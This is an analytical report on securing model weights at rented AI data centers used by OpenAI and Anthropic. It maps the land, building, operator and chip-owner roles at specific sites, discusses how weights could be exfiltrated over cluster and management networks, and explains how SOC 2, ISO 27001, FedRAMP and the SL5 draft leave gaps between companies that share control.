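*Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes NCC Group's work as a review of the Nitro design, focused on specific claims about the commands that administrators use. AWS commissioned the review in the last quarter of 2022, and NCC Group published it in May 2023. NCC Group also examined how AWS develops and deploys the Nitro software. It remarks that AWS chose a design in which a malicious compromise would do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

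Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists the seven statements that AWS says the review validated:

- AWS employees have no way to log in to the underlying server.
- No administrative command can reach customer content on it.
- Employees have no way to read customer content in local storage or in encrypted remote volumes.
- Employees have no way to read encrypted data on the network.
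- Every administrative command requires authentication and authorisation.
- AWS logs all use of these commands.
- Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can install code directly.

NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design", as quoted by Liguori, an AWS vice president. That wording limits the finding to the design. A design review can show that the plan includes no hidden way in for employees, but not that every server in a particular hall matches the plan or that three years of later changes have preserved the design.

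The seven statements are also narrower than AWS's claim that nobody can access the memory of a customer's machine. They cover logins, commands, storage, networks and software updates, but not physical attacks such as TEE.fail. AWS has treated physical attacks as a separate problem. In a post on its security blog, it described memory encryption, which it offers on some types of server, as an additional defense against physical attacks on memory. The other physical defenses described in AWS's *Nitro System security in context* are conventional: guards, cameras, intrusion alarms and at least two rounds of two-factor authentication before staff can reach the data center floor.

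In more recent slides, AWS (2026) claims that the design also keeps data confidential on AI accelerators, that the Nitro Security Chip protects against physical attacks, and that AWS's service terms include the limits on operator access. The service terms may matter most to a laboratory, which could sue if AWS broke them. The seven statements from 2023 do not cover accelerators, so an assessor should ask AWS for evidence about the specific accelerator servers the laboratory rents.

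AWS also offers Nitro Enclaves, isolated areas inside a customer's virtual machine that protect data from the customer's own administrators. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises developers to assume that an attacker controls the surrounding virtual machine, because only that machine has direct access to the enclave. An enclave could help a laboratory guard against its own staff, but it would still depend on AWS's hypervisor.

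AWS designs the Nitro cards, their chips and their firmware itself, which a neocloud that buys standard servers cannot easily copy. A laboratory that moved its work from AWS to its own machines in a rented hall would also have to build something similar, or its model weights could be less protected, at least against remote administrators.

### The cluster network

Guo and Tomlinson distinguish links such as NVLink, which join accelerators within a rack, from high-speed networks such as InfiniBand, which join the racks. These networks use remote direct memory access, which lets one server read or write another's memory without involving the other's operating system.

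The technique makes training fast, but it relies on the network's settings for much of the access control that logins provide elsewhere. On a shared cluster, the network manager assigns each customer a partition, a group of servers that can reach only each other. An administrator who added one of his own servers to the laboratory's partition might be able to request data directly from the memory of the laboratory's machines. He could also set a switch to send him a copy of the traffic on one of its ports. During training, that traffic includes updates to the model's weights.

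The laboratory would have trouble detecting either. The Foundation for American Innovation found that common security standards assume most traffic flows in and out of a data center, where firewalls can inspect it. In a training cluster, by far the most traffic flows between servers, and the networks that connect accelerators have no points for inspecting it. Monitoring tools used on ordinary corporate networks may also be unable to keep up.

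Encryption between servers would protect against someone copying the traffic, though not necessarily against an extra server. AWS says that its recent network cards encrypt ordinary traffic between customers' machines without slowing it. Neoclouds vary in what they encrypt, and an assessor should ask specifically about the network that carries training data, because a provider may encrypt only the slower general-purpose network.

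Network cards with their own processors can also separate customers. The provider puts its rules on the card, and a customer with root access to the server cannot remove them. This protects a laboratory from the provider's other customers, but it also puts a computer that the provider administers in the path of everything the server sends.

Some laboratories now train one model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables, and warn that attackers could intercept the traffic. These links can also involve a company that an assessment of either building would miss, such as the owner of the fiber or the firm that maintains it. If the laboratory encrypts the traffic at each end with its own keys, that company can interrupt training but cannot read the traffic.

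### How stolen weights could leave

A thief who copies model weights inside a cluster still has to get the copy out. In an IAPS report that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich identify three ways to do this without physically carrying the weights. The thief can send them over the main network, the management network or a covert channel, which hides data in something not meant to carry it.

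Laboratories can watch the main network most easily, since their own systems use it. The management network is harder for them to watch at a rented site, where another company runs it and may see no reason to look for large files there. This network reaches every server, and engineers outside the building need remote access to it. The Foundation for American Innovation, which studied only sites with one owner, calls the management plane a "blast radius multiplier" and recommends treating it as "Tier-0", the class of systems that would give an attacker control of all the others if compromised. This means isolating the network, restricting access to the BMCs, monitoring them where possible and vetting the companies that supply firmware. A Lava Labs report, as covered by SecurityWeek, also lists an insecure management plane among its ten main risks for AI infrastructure.

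The laboratory may never hear of a break-in on a network it doesn't run. IAPS notes that the law does not require most AI companies to report incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023. IAPS wants governments and AI companies to share information about attacks and near misses. A laboratory can get some of the benefit by contractually requiring the cluster operator to report any intrusion into the management plane, including one on another customer's machines, within a fixed number of hours.

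A speed limit like the one in the SL5 draft would help on this network too. Many management ports run at one gigabit per second, at which a thief could copy out a two-terabyte set of model weights in about four and a half hours. A BMC's small processor might be slower, but the thief could divide the work among many of them. The legitimate traffic leaving a management network is mostly temperature readings, logs and status reports, which may need only a few megabits per second. If the network's only exit allowed ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than 18 days and would crowd out the status reports, which somebody would probably notice.

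The limit on data leaving the cluster works only if the thief cannot change it. A cluster operator's network administrator could raise it for one night and restore it in the morning. To prevent this, the laboratory could own the device that enforces the limit at the cluster's exit and keep its passwords, while the cluster operator runs everything behind it.

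## Who holds which role at sites used by OpenAI and Anthropic

A laboratory that wants to own the device at a cluster's exit has to negotiate with the company that runs the cluster. The laboratory presumably knows which company that is, but outsiders often do not, even at some of the largest AI sites in the United States.

The table covers seven sites that OpenAI or Anthropic uses or plans to use. "Documented" means a company involved has stated the fact in a filing, an announcement or a call with investors. "Reported" means journalists or independent researchers have stated it. "Open" means the accounts discussed below do not settle the point, though a lease, permit or county record might. Lancium is an energy company, Crusoe a data center developer and Blue Owl an investment firm. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI subsidiary of the rocket company SpaceX and develops the Grok models, which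 compete with Anthropic's Claude.

| Site | Land | Building | Facility operator | Chip owner | Cluster operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Lancium (reported) | Crusoe and Blue Owl (reported) | Open | Oracle (reported) | Open; probably Oracle | OpenAI (documented) |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Open | TeraWulf (documented) | Open | AI XPV Platform (reported) | Fluidstack (reported) | Anthropic (reported) |
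| Abernathy, Texas | Aligned Data Centers (documented) | FS AB LLC (documented) | Open | Open; probably AI XPV Platform | Open; probably Fluidstack | Anthropic (reported) |
| Hawesville, Kentucky (opens 2027) | TeraWulf, with a minority partner (documented) | TeraWulf (documented) | Open | Open | Open | Anthropic (documented) |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Open | SpaceX (reported) | Open | SpaceX (reported) | Open; probably SpaceXAI | Anthropic (documented) |
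| Colossus II, Tennessee and Mississippi | Open | SpaceX (reported) | Open | SpaceX (reported) | Open; probably SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI and Anthropic (documented) |
| Amazon's campus in Indiana | Open | Amazon (reported) | Amazon (reported) | Amazon (reported) | Amazon (reported) | Anthropic (reported) |

Every row has a user and a building owner, but only one has a facility operator and only two have a cluster operator. There is no column for server repair because it would have been empty. This is probably because investors and lenders want to know who owns a building and who pays for it, so companies publish that. Companies have no similar reason to announce who employs the guards, and some reason not to, since an attacker could use a list of contractors. An empty cell is therefore not a sign of poor security, but it does mean that the public knows least about the people with the most access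 to the machines.

### Abilene

Abilene is the first of several campuses that OpenAI plans under the name Stargate. According to press reports, Lancium owns the land, Crusoe and Blue Owl own the buildings, and Oracle has leased the site for 15 years. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026, supports Oracle's reported role, listing it as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment in the campus's eight buildings draws 824 megawatts and that the campus cost $31.2 billion.

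If the reports are right, OpenAI is a customer of Oracle, which is a tenant. To change how the guards work, OpenAI would have to persuade Oracle, which might then have to persuade its landlord.

On 10 September 2026, Clay Magouyrk of Oracle told investors that six of the site's eight buildings "have now been delivered to the customer". If Oracle were the landlord, "delivered" would mean that it had handed over the space. Epoch AI takes Oracle to be the chip owner and not the facility operator, so it assumes that the chips are installed and ready to use. That is the more natural reading, though it depends on the meaning of one word. The exact handover date matters for security because installers can work on the servers before then without putting OpenAI's data at risk, but may need an escort afterwards.

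Epoch AI rules out Oracle as the facility operator but doesn't name another company. Crusoe is the likely candidate, since it developed the campus and announced that the first phase was live on 30 September 2025, but a developer can have another company run a hall it built. Oracle, which began delivering server racks in June 2025 according to OpenAI, is probably responsible for repairs. It could send its own technicians, the manufacturer's or a contractor's, and OpenAI's contract may or may not let OpenAI object to any of them.

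Construction crews worked beside operating data halls for more than a year. Epoch AI dates the first building's opening to late September 2025 and estimates that the last two opened around 1 November 2026. It inferred some of these dates from satellite images, partly by checking whether cars or construction trucks were parked outside a building. Such images are good evidence of when a hall opens, but they can't show who employs the people working there.

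The public record has more detail about the layout of the campus than about who works there. An air permit application for the first two buildings includes blueprints, and a filing with the Texas licensing department lists four data halls and an office in the second building. A profile of the project describes its substations.

The campus also has its own gas-fired power plant. Epoch AI saw five turbines in place and five more under construction in September 2025, and the plant looked complete by March 2026. An assessment should also cover the company that runs the plant, because it may be able to interrupt OpenAI's work without entering a data hall, depending on how much the campus relies on the plant rather than the grid.

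OpenAI's contract may be shorter than Oracle's lease. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025) describes OpenAI's agreement with Oracle as worth $300 billion over five years. If Abilene falls under that agreement, Oracle could hold the halls for about a decade after OpenAI's term ends, and it could let another customer into one building while OpenAI remained in the next. OpenAI would need a clause giving it exclusive use of the campus, or at least notice of new customers there.

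### What "directly" covers at the Fluidstack sites

When Anthropic announced its $50 billion data center plan in November 2025, it named two states but no sites. It said the data centers would be "custom built for Anthropic", open during 2026 and bring about 800 permanent jobs. It said it had chosen Fluidstack for its ability to deliver gigawatts of power quickly. Fluidstack said the permanent jobs would pay nearly $144,000 a year on average, which suggests that many are for skilled technicians and engineers.

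Neither company said who would employ those people. Presumably some will work for Fluidstack, some for landlords and some for contractors. Whose background checks apply to each person will depend on the employer. Staffing one post around the clock takes about 4.7 employees, so 800 people could cover roughly 170 such posts across all the sites, or fewer if many of them work office hours.

Everything else about these sites comes from other companies' filings and from researchers who traced the financing. The least certain claim is Epoch AI's, that "Texas and New York" refers to Abernathy and Lake Mariner. It is probably right, because TeraWulf had already disclosed projects with Fluidstack in both states, and Google supports Fluidstack's leases at both sites, which makes sense if Google's TPUs are to go there. The landlords and the Google guarantees are more certain, because TeraWulf described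 them in securities filings.

According to Epoch AI, AI XPV Platform owns the TPUs at Lake Mariner and Fluidstack is the operator. Cape Fear Advisors' work independently supports only the ownership claim. The same division of roles is a reasonable guess for Abernathy. It is unclear at either site who guards the doors or services the cooling, since Fluidstack could run the servers while its landlord runs the building.

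"Custom built" may also overstate Anthropic's influence on the design. TeraWulf disclosed its projects with Fluidstack before Anthropic announced anything, so the buildings may have been well advanced by the time Anthropic could ask for thicker walls or separate routes for cooling engineers. However, Anthropic may have been privately involved from the start. An assessor could settle this by comparing the dates on the design drawings with the date of Anthropic's contract.

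#### A landlord changes hands

In July 2026, TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1% stake in the Abernathy venture to an investor group led by Fluidstack, according to CNA's *TeraWulf jumps on $19 billion data center lease deal with Anthropic*. News Anyway's *Anthropic Kentucky Data Center Signs 20-Year Lease at Former Smelter Site* (2026) gives the price as $530 million and the size of the campus as 168 megawatts. Because Fluidstack is the tenant at Abernathy, the sale would give the group it leads control of its landlord.

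If the tenant defaults, the landlord and Google choose a new one together, and the sale complicates this procedure. If Fluidstack leads the landlord's owners, it could have a say in choosing its own successor, or its insolvency could disrupt both sides of the lease. The seriousness of these risks depends on the size of Fluidstack's share and on whether the parties changed the agreement when the stake was sold. An assessment based on ownership would have to be redone after the sale, but a list of staff might need no update, because the sale may not have changed who holds a badge or administrator account.

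#### What Anthropic holds itself

Bloomberg wrote that Anthropic had taken the project on directly, meaning "rather than through cloud-computing partners" such as Amazon and Google. "Directly" is accurate in that sense, because Anthropic picked the company that would deliver the sites and leases the racks in its own name.

At Lake Mariner, Anthropic leases its racks from companies other than Fluidstack, so it could in principle dismiss Fluidstack as cluster operator and keep the racks. But Fluidstack would still be the tenant of the halls. A new operator would have to work in space Fluidstack controls, or Anthropic would have to move the racks to another building with enough power, which could take years to find. An assessor should therefore look for a clause that lets a replacement operator work in the halls if Fluidstack loses the work, because it may matter more for security than any term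 in the equipment leases.

Anthropic took on the project without its cloud partners, but one of them, Google, could still gain access to the data halls through its guarantee if Fluidstack defaults.

### Kentucky and the Anthropic Direct strategy

Anthropic leases directly from TeraWulf at Hawesville, Kentucky, with no neocloud between them, so it can write its security requirements into the lease and enforce them against the landlord itself. TeraWulf bought the 750-acre site of a closed aluminium smelter from Century Aluminum, which kept a 6.8% stake in the redevelopment, according to News Anyway. TeraWulf expects to bring the first capacity online in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.

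Three of the columns for Hawesville are open, and Anthropic may not have settled them yet. If so, it still has time to influence who runs the building, which it may not have had at Abernathy. TeraWulf expects the lease to be backed by investment-grade credit, which probably means that a company with a strong credit rating will guarantee the rent. At Abernathy, the guarantor received the right to take over the lease. Anthropic could ask any guarantor at Hawesville to promise that, if it takes over the lease, it will keep the existing guards and operator for a fixed period.

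Accounts differ on whether Anthropic plans to run data centers itself. In June 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Anthropic planned to lease and manage its own data centers and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements totaling over a gigawatt, according to CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google*. By November, after Anthropic had published its prospectus, IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reported that others would operate the facilities on Anthropic's behalf under its Anthropic Direct strategy.

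The later account deserves more weight because it follows Anthropic's disclosures to investors, which the company is legally accountable for. The Information relied on unnamed sources, and the plans may have changed in the meantime. Both accounts could also be true if "manage" means choosing and supervising operators, or if Anthropic intends to run a few sites and leave the rest to partners. The difference matters a lot to an assessor, because Anthropic's own employees would keep the access list at a site it managed itself, but the company would have to rely on audits and contract terms if it only supervised an operator.

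IBTimes UK adds that the strategy separates Anthropic's commitments for data center space from those for hardware. This gives Anthropic some freedom to change one supplier without the other, which it does not have with a cloud contract. It also creates more handovers between companies, and someone needs to check what is passed on at each one.

Anthropic only rents at these sites. Macquarie and GIC will own the Theseus platform, and The Next Web wrote of its sites that Anthropic "will not own them, will not build them, and will not fund them". SpaceXAI is the only AI developer in the table that seems to own and run its data centers, and it rents much of their capacity to Anthropic.

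### A rival's clusters

In the registration statement for its share sale in May 2026, SpaceX said it had signed "Cloud Services Agreements" with Anthropic for "access to compute capacity across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", two groups of data centers in Tennessee and Mississippi, at $1.25 billion a month (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX also said it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II.

Anthropic said in its S-1, quoted by Hindustan Times, that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under the deal, over terms extending into 2029. It expects SpaceXAI to finish delivering the capacity in December 2026, after which the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the monthly figure from May.

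#### Who runs the machines

Neither company states in these passages who administers the servers, but SpaceX's wording suggests that it does. SpaceX calls the contracts services agreements and calls Anthropic a customer. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX told investors the deal was a way to "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure". A provider that sells computing as a service normally runs the machines with its own staff. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which retells an article in Fortune, reports that the chips belong to SpaceX.

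Anthropic's S-1 supports the same conclusion. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has equipment leases for its Broadcom racks but has only agreed to spend money with SpaceXAI. If the accounting matches that description, Anthropic probably does not control the SpaceXAI machines even in the accounting sense. SpaceXAI is therefore the likely cluster operator at both sites and probably decides who repairs the servers.

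The companies have not made clear how far SpaceXAI's access goes. It may rent out whole servers, as neoclouds commonly do, or supply a more managed service in which its administrators can also log in to the operating system. Anthropic could reduce the exposure in either case with confidential computing, but the Deep Dive article lists Nvidia H100, H200 and GB200 chips at Colossus 1, and an assessor would have to ask about each type separately.

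#### One customer at Colossus 1, two at Colossus II

Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, so no other customer's software should be running there. SpaceX had moved its own training to Colossus II, where Anthropic also has capacity. Because Anthropic had already taken all of Colossus 1 in May, most of the capacity it added by October must be at Colossus II or another site.

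SpaceX intends to keep using the data centers itself. It told investors that it had enough capacity for both its own models and its obligations to customers, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*. The same company may therefore configure the network partition between Claude and Grok at Colossus II and employ the people who would gain most from crossing it. Giving Claude and Grok separate storage, management networks and administrators would be much safer than relying on a partition alone.

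The Deep Dive reported that Anthropic would use the computing capacity mainly to serve Claude to its subscribers. This puts finished weights on the machines, which a competitor could run or study immediately if it obtained them. A half-trained checkpoint would be less useful to a competitor.

SpaceX has good reasons to protect Anthropic. IBTimes UK reports that one unnamed customer brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that Bloomberg's source identified the customer as Anthropic. SpaceX also expects to sign similar contracts with others. If Anthropic caught SpaceX copying its model weights, SpaceX could lose that revenue and potential new customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a further reason to protect Anthropic, which SpaceX may lack, because they have invested in it.

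These incentives act on the company and may not restrain an individual. An engineer who helps build Grok could copy a rival's weights to get ahead at work, or take what he learned to another employer. The most useful thing Anthropic could ask of SpaceXAI is probably a rule barring Grok developers from holding administrator accounts or access badges for the machines that serve Claude. Anthropic would also want the logs so that it could check that SpaceXAI follows the rule.

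#### Leaving on 90 days' notice

Either side can give notice to end the agreements once the initial periods run out in January and March 2027. Infobae calculates in *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) that the contracts could end in late April and late June if either side gave notice as early as possible. Anthropic could leave this way if it became unhappy with SpaceXAI's security.

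The threat would be hard to carry out. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $9.3 billion a quarter. It spent $5.6 billion on all its computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infobae. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has told investors its customers consistently want more computing than it has. Few suppliers could replace that much capacity within 90 days.

SpaceXAI can also give notice. Infobae reported that a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X in November. According to the summary, the contract would not run past mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this. Elon Musk, SpaceX's head, replied that the company was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. By 17 November, neither side had publicly given notice.

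When the contracts end, SpaceXAI, which trains competing models, will get back servers whose drives may still hold Claude's weights. If Anthropic has encrypted the drives with its own keys, it can make the data unreadable by destroying the keys on the last day. Otherwise it has to trust SpaceXAI to wipe the drives, or send people to watch. It is better to settle this while both sides still want the contract, because SpaceXAI will have less reason to let Anthropic's people in once the payments stop.

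SpaceXAI's position also shows the limits of owning a site. SpaceX built these data centers for its AI unit, which trains there on chips that SpaceX reportedly owns. SpaceX then had machines to spare, so it let Anthropic, a competitor, use them. SpaceXAI now has some of the same problems as a tenant, because it shares the sites with Anthropic's work and any Anthropic staff who come to look after it.

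### Amazon's campus in Indiana

Amazon comes closest to filling every role except user. Observer reports that Anthropic calls Amazon its "primary training partner" and that Amazon supplies Anthropic with Amazon-designed chips and a cluster called Project Rainier. According to press accounts, the largest part of that cluster is on a campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic and operates.

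When one company is responsible for the whole site, fewer problems can go unaddressed because no contract covers them. If a cooling contractor's login and an administrator's account both show unusual activity on the same night, one security team can see both. Together with the Nitro design, this is the best public case for letting a specialist hold every role.

The case is weaker for Indiana because Anthropic's work there runs on Amazon's Trainium accelerators, which the statements NCC Group examined did not cover. The table lists Amazon as the facility operator, but other firms may employ some of the staff, since hyperscalers commonly contract out guarding, electrical work and cleaning.

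When one company holds every role, its records are also harder to check. Amazon would hold both the door log and the repair orders, so a mistake or cover-up in one could reappear in the other. Anthropic could partly make up for this by sending its own people to observe repairs unannounced and comparing their notes with Amazon's records.

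## What audits and certificates show when several companies share control

A laboratory that cannot watch a provider's staff usually asks for an audit report. For American cloud and data center companies this is normally a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm tests a company's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The company's management first writes a description of the system, covering its services, buildings, software and staff. The auditor tests only the controls in that description, not those at buildings management leaves out. For example, Digital Realty's report on its German sites gives a tenant in Virginia no evidence about the guards at its own site. Management also chooses most of the criteria. Only security is compulsory, so a report may not cover confidentiality, which is closer to a laboratory's worry about its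 weights.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A data hall that opens in October could therefore hold model weights for most of a year before an auditor reports on whether its door controls worked. Guo and Tomlinson similarly object that audits in general rely on snapshots, while the data and models at an AI site keep changing. They want an automated log entry each time someone or something handles the data.

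### Suppliers inside and outside the boundary

Accountants call a supplier that performs part of the audited service a subservice organisation. Linford & Co, an audit firm, gives data centers and cloud hosts as examples, so a neocloud's landlord would normally count as one. The audited company's management can deal with such a supplier in two ways.

Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves the supplier's controls out. According to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, the audited company still has to describe what the supplier does and which types of control it expects the supplier to have. A neocloud's report might list "the landlord restricts entry to the data hall" as an expected control, even though the auditor didn't test it. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the supplier's controls, and one report covers both companies.

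The inclusive method is better for the reader but rare. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that the supplier has to cooperate and give the auditor access, which is hard to organise. It is easier for a landlord with forty tenants to hire one auditor and send every tenant the report than to host forty auditors, and the landlord's auditor may well test the guards more thoroughly than any single tenant's would. Carving out the landlord is therefore normal practice and doesn't suggest that a neocloud is hiding something, but the reader then has to get the landlord's report separately.

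The reader also has to look for controls that the audited company assumes its customers will run, known as complementary user entity controls. Open Exam Prep's *Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, a study guide for accountants, gives the example of a payroll company whose figures are right only if its customer checks changes to the staff records. At a data center, the landlord commonly assumes that tenants will keep their access lists up to date. A tenant that does not read the report's list of these controls may not know that it is responsible for this.

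An auditor can give a clean opinion on a company's controls as a whole and still list individual test failures, called exceptions, later in the report. The audit firm Schellman advises companies whose audits leave out a supplier's controls to read the supplier's audit report for its opinion and exceptions, and to check that they run the controls the supplier expects of them.

The AICPA also offers a cybersecurity risk management examination, which has a wider boundary. It makes a company's management responsible for all the controls in the company's security program, including those that a third party performs, according to an AICPA comparison on the Department of Labor's website (Department of Labor, 2022). A laboratory that commissioned this examination of itself would have to describe the controls at its rented sites, but its auditor would still need the providers' help to test them.

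### The scope printed on an ISO 27001 certificate

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited firm checks that the organisation identifies its risks, chooses controls and reviews them. The organisation decides which offices, services and teams its security management system covers. In setting this scope, it must consider where its work depends on other organisations, and it must put the scope in writing.

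A neocloud's certificate might cover "the development and support of cloud services from the company's London office". That certificate could be valid even if no certifying auditor had visited a data hall. A laboratory should also ask for the Statement of Applicability, in which the neocloud justifies including or leaving out each of the 93 controls in the standard's annex. If the neocloud has left out the controls on physical entry because its landlord handles them, the laboratory also needs the landlord's certificate, with a scope that includes the right building.

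### Inherited, shared or the customer's own

US federal practice is more explicit about which company does what. SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, distinguishes common controls, which one part of an organisation runs and many systems inherit, from controls that belong to a single system and from hybrids of the two. FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, applies the same idea between companies. For each control, the cloud company's security plan shows whether the company runs it, the customer runs it, both share it, or the company inherits it from another service that already has FedRAMP approval. Customers receive a table of the controls they must run in whole or in part.

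FedRAMP's control labels are more useful to an assessor than a SOC 2 report, which lists its assumptions at the back, because a missing label is easy to spot. A provider can label a control "inherited" only if it comes from a service that already has FedRAMP approval. Colocation landlords often have no such approval, so a neocloud that rents from one should have to include the landlord's door security in its own assessment. The "shared" label is weaker because it can hide a disagreement about which company is responsible for what. A laboratory also gets this information only from providers that sell to federal agencies, and a data hall built to train one company's commercial models may never need FedRAMP approval.

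### One badge and three clean reports

Physical access authorisation (PE-2 in SP 800-53) is a simple control. Somebody has to keep a list of the people who may enter, issue their badges, review the list from time to time and remove people who no longer need access.

In a hypothetical case, a landlord controls the doors, a neocloud rents the hall and administers the servers, and a laboratory uses them. The neocloud has hired a cabling firm and put the firm's technicians on its access list. One technician leaves the firm in March, and the firm tells no one. The landlord, the neocloud and the laboratory each have an audit that year.

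| Company | What its auditor tested | Exceptions | What the auditor left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Guards disabled each badge within a day of a tenant's request | None | Whether tenants sent requests when they should have |
| Neocloud | Managers requested removal within a day when an employee left | None | The landlord's doors; departures at contractors |
| Laboratory | Staff obtained and read the neocloud's report | None | The neocloud's and landlord's controls |

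The landlord's auditor sampled the requests that tenants had sent, and no tenant had sent one for this technician. The neocloud's auditor sampled the payroll, which never included the technician. The badge still opens the hall in August. All three reports are accurate and nobody was careless, but the audits missed the active badge because no auditor had both the cabling firm's personnel records and the landlord's badge records.

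The neocloud could have caught the mistake by reviewing its access list. The landlord's report would probably list that review as a control that tenants are expected to perform, but the landlord's auditor has no reason to check whether a particular tenant does it. The neocloud's auditor would check only if the neocloud had included the review in its own system description. An assessor can find this kind of gap from the two reports by checking whether the neocloud's auditor tested each control that the landlord expects of its tenants.

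An assessor can also look for the technician directly. Suppose the landlord's system has 200 working badges for the hall, and four belong to people who have left their jobs. An assessor who picks 25 badges at random and asks the employers about them will miss all four about 58% of the time. Checking all 200 names against current staff lists would find them and might take a day, provided the landlord hands over the badge list. An auditor using the inclusive method could do the same comparison, because the audit would cover the landlord.

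FedRAMP's labels would help only a little here. PE-2, the control for physical access authorizations, would correctly be labeled as shared, but the technician would keep the badge unless the plan also specified who reports when a contractor's employees leave.

The sites in Texas and New York involve more companies than this example, and some of the audit dates will not match. For example, the landlord's audit year might end in December and the neocloud's in March. If the guard company changes in January, the change falls in the period covered by the neocloud's current report, but the landlord is carved out of that report. The landlord's own reports will not cover the change until the next one.

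### Standards written with AI in mind

Even audits with no gaps between them would fall short if the standards overlooked what a laboratory needs to protect. In a February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation surveyed widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001, SP 800-53, two other NIST documents on general cybersecurity, NIST's framework for AI risks and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It looked for places where each standard's assumptions about a system's layout, or about where defenders can inspect or block traffic, fail in a data center that trains frontier models.

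The foundation concluded that none of these standards was designed for AI training, though much of their content remains sound for ordinary computing and is a necessary base for AI sites. They do not classify weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and they have no common terms for incidents such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering. They also rarely require protection against radio and electrical emissions outside classified settings.

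Missing definitions cause more trouble when several companies share a site. If a landlord's contract defines a security incident as an outage or a loss of personal data, a guard who finds an unknown device under the floor may have no duty to tell the laboratory. If the device were found in the laboratory's own building, its security team would probably hear about it the same day.

The foundation studied only training sites with one owner and one tenant, and left other ownership models to later work. This was a sensible way to start, since the technical problems are difficult enough without a chain of leases. But the analysis does not cover what happens at the boundary between a landlord's audit and a neocloud's, who pays to alter a building when the owner and the user disagree, or the rented sites that serve finished models. Among the sites used by OpenAI and Anthropic, Amazon's Indiana campus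 is close to the one-owner, one-tenant case, while the Fluidstack sites are far from it.

The foundation itself suggests an overlay, a set of additions and adjustments to an existing standard. It would start from the controls that NIST recommends for high-impact systems and record where the management plane and the networks between accelerators need something different. One owner could do this alone, but at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Anthropic would each have part of the information.

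#### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues published an overlay of this kind a month later. Their draft, version 0.1, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Its technical side has about 100 members, including laboratory engineers, government specialists and colocation companies. The acknowledgements name security chiefs or their deputies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Fluidstack, with the caveat that this does not imply endorsement. People from most links in the chain therefore had some part in the draft.

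The draft repeats NIST's wording for each control, then adds guidance or fills in a blank. For unescorted access, for example, NIST lets an organisation choose what authorisation to require, and the draft fills the blank with its escort rule. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Later versions are supposed to build on the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold classified data.

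The draft's boundary follows the data, unlike that of a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. Every facility on the protected network has to meet the requirements, including a laboratory's remote offices and any other data centers. A company could not exclude a rented hall on the grounds that a landlord owns it.

NIST's control SA-4, on buying systems and services, requires contracts to include the "allocation of responsibility or identification of parties responsible" for security, privacy and supply chain risk. Thiergart and colleagues add material to SA-4 on security features in accelerators and shielded racks, but they do not suggest how a laboratory, a neocloud and a landlord should split the duties, so each contract has to specify the split.

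Another control, SR-3(3), requires a main contractor to put the same security controls into its subcontractors' contracts. The draft's guidance extends the checks to "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". A guard company can easily be that far removed from the laboratory if the laboratory hires a neocloud, the neocloud rents from a landlord, and the landlord hires the guards.

This works well for a cabling firm that the neocloud hires after signing with the laboratory, because the neocloud can refuse to hire a firm that won't accept the terms. It is harder with a landlord, which is not really a subcontractor and may have signed its lease before the laboratory arrived. If that happened at the Fluidstack sites, Anthropic's requirements could be added to the leases only if the landlord agreed. Fluidstack could instead promise Anthropic that the landlord will comply, and accept liability itself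 if the landlord does not. Anthropic might then get compensation for a failure, but the guards' instructions would not change.

### Which companies the rules bind

SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the SL5 draft are voluntary unless a contract requires them. Recent law and government guidance on frontier AI mostly apply to the laboratory, and apply to the companies that run its sites only in special cases.

| Rule | Who has to comply | What it covers at a computing site | Can the laboratory's auditor enter a provider's site? |
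|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Security of the model and its physical infrastructure | No general right |
| FedRAMP | Cloud companies that sell to federal agencies | The approved cloud service | No; the provider's own assessor examines it |
| NIST's draft on AI data centers | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | Computing systems, without the building or staff | No |
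| Illinois audit law | Large developers of frontier models | The developer's practices for securing unreleased weights | No express right |

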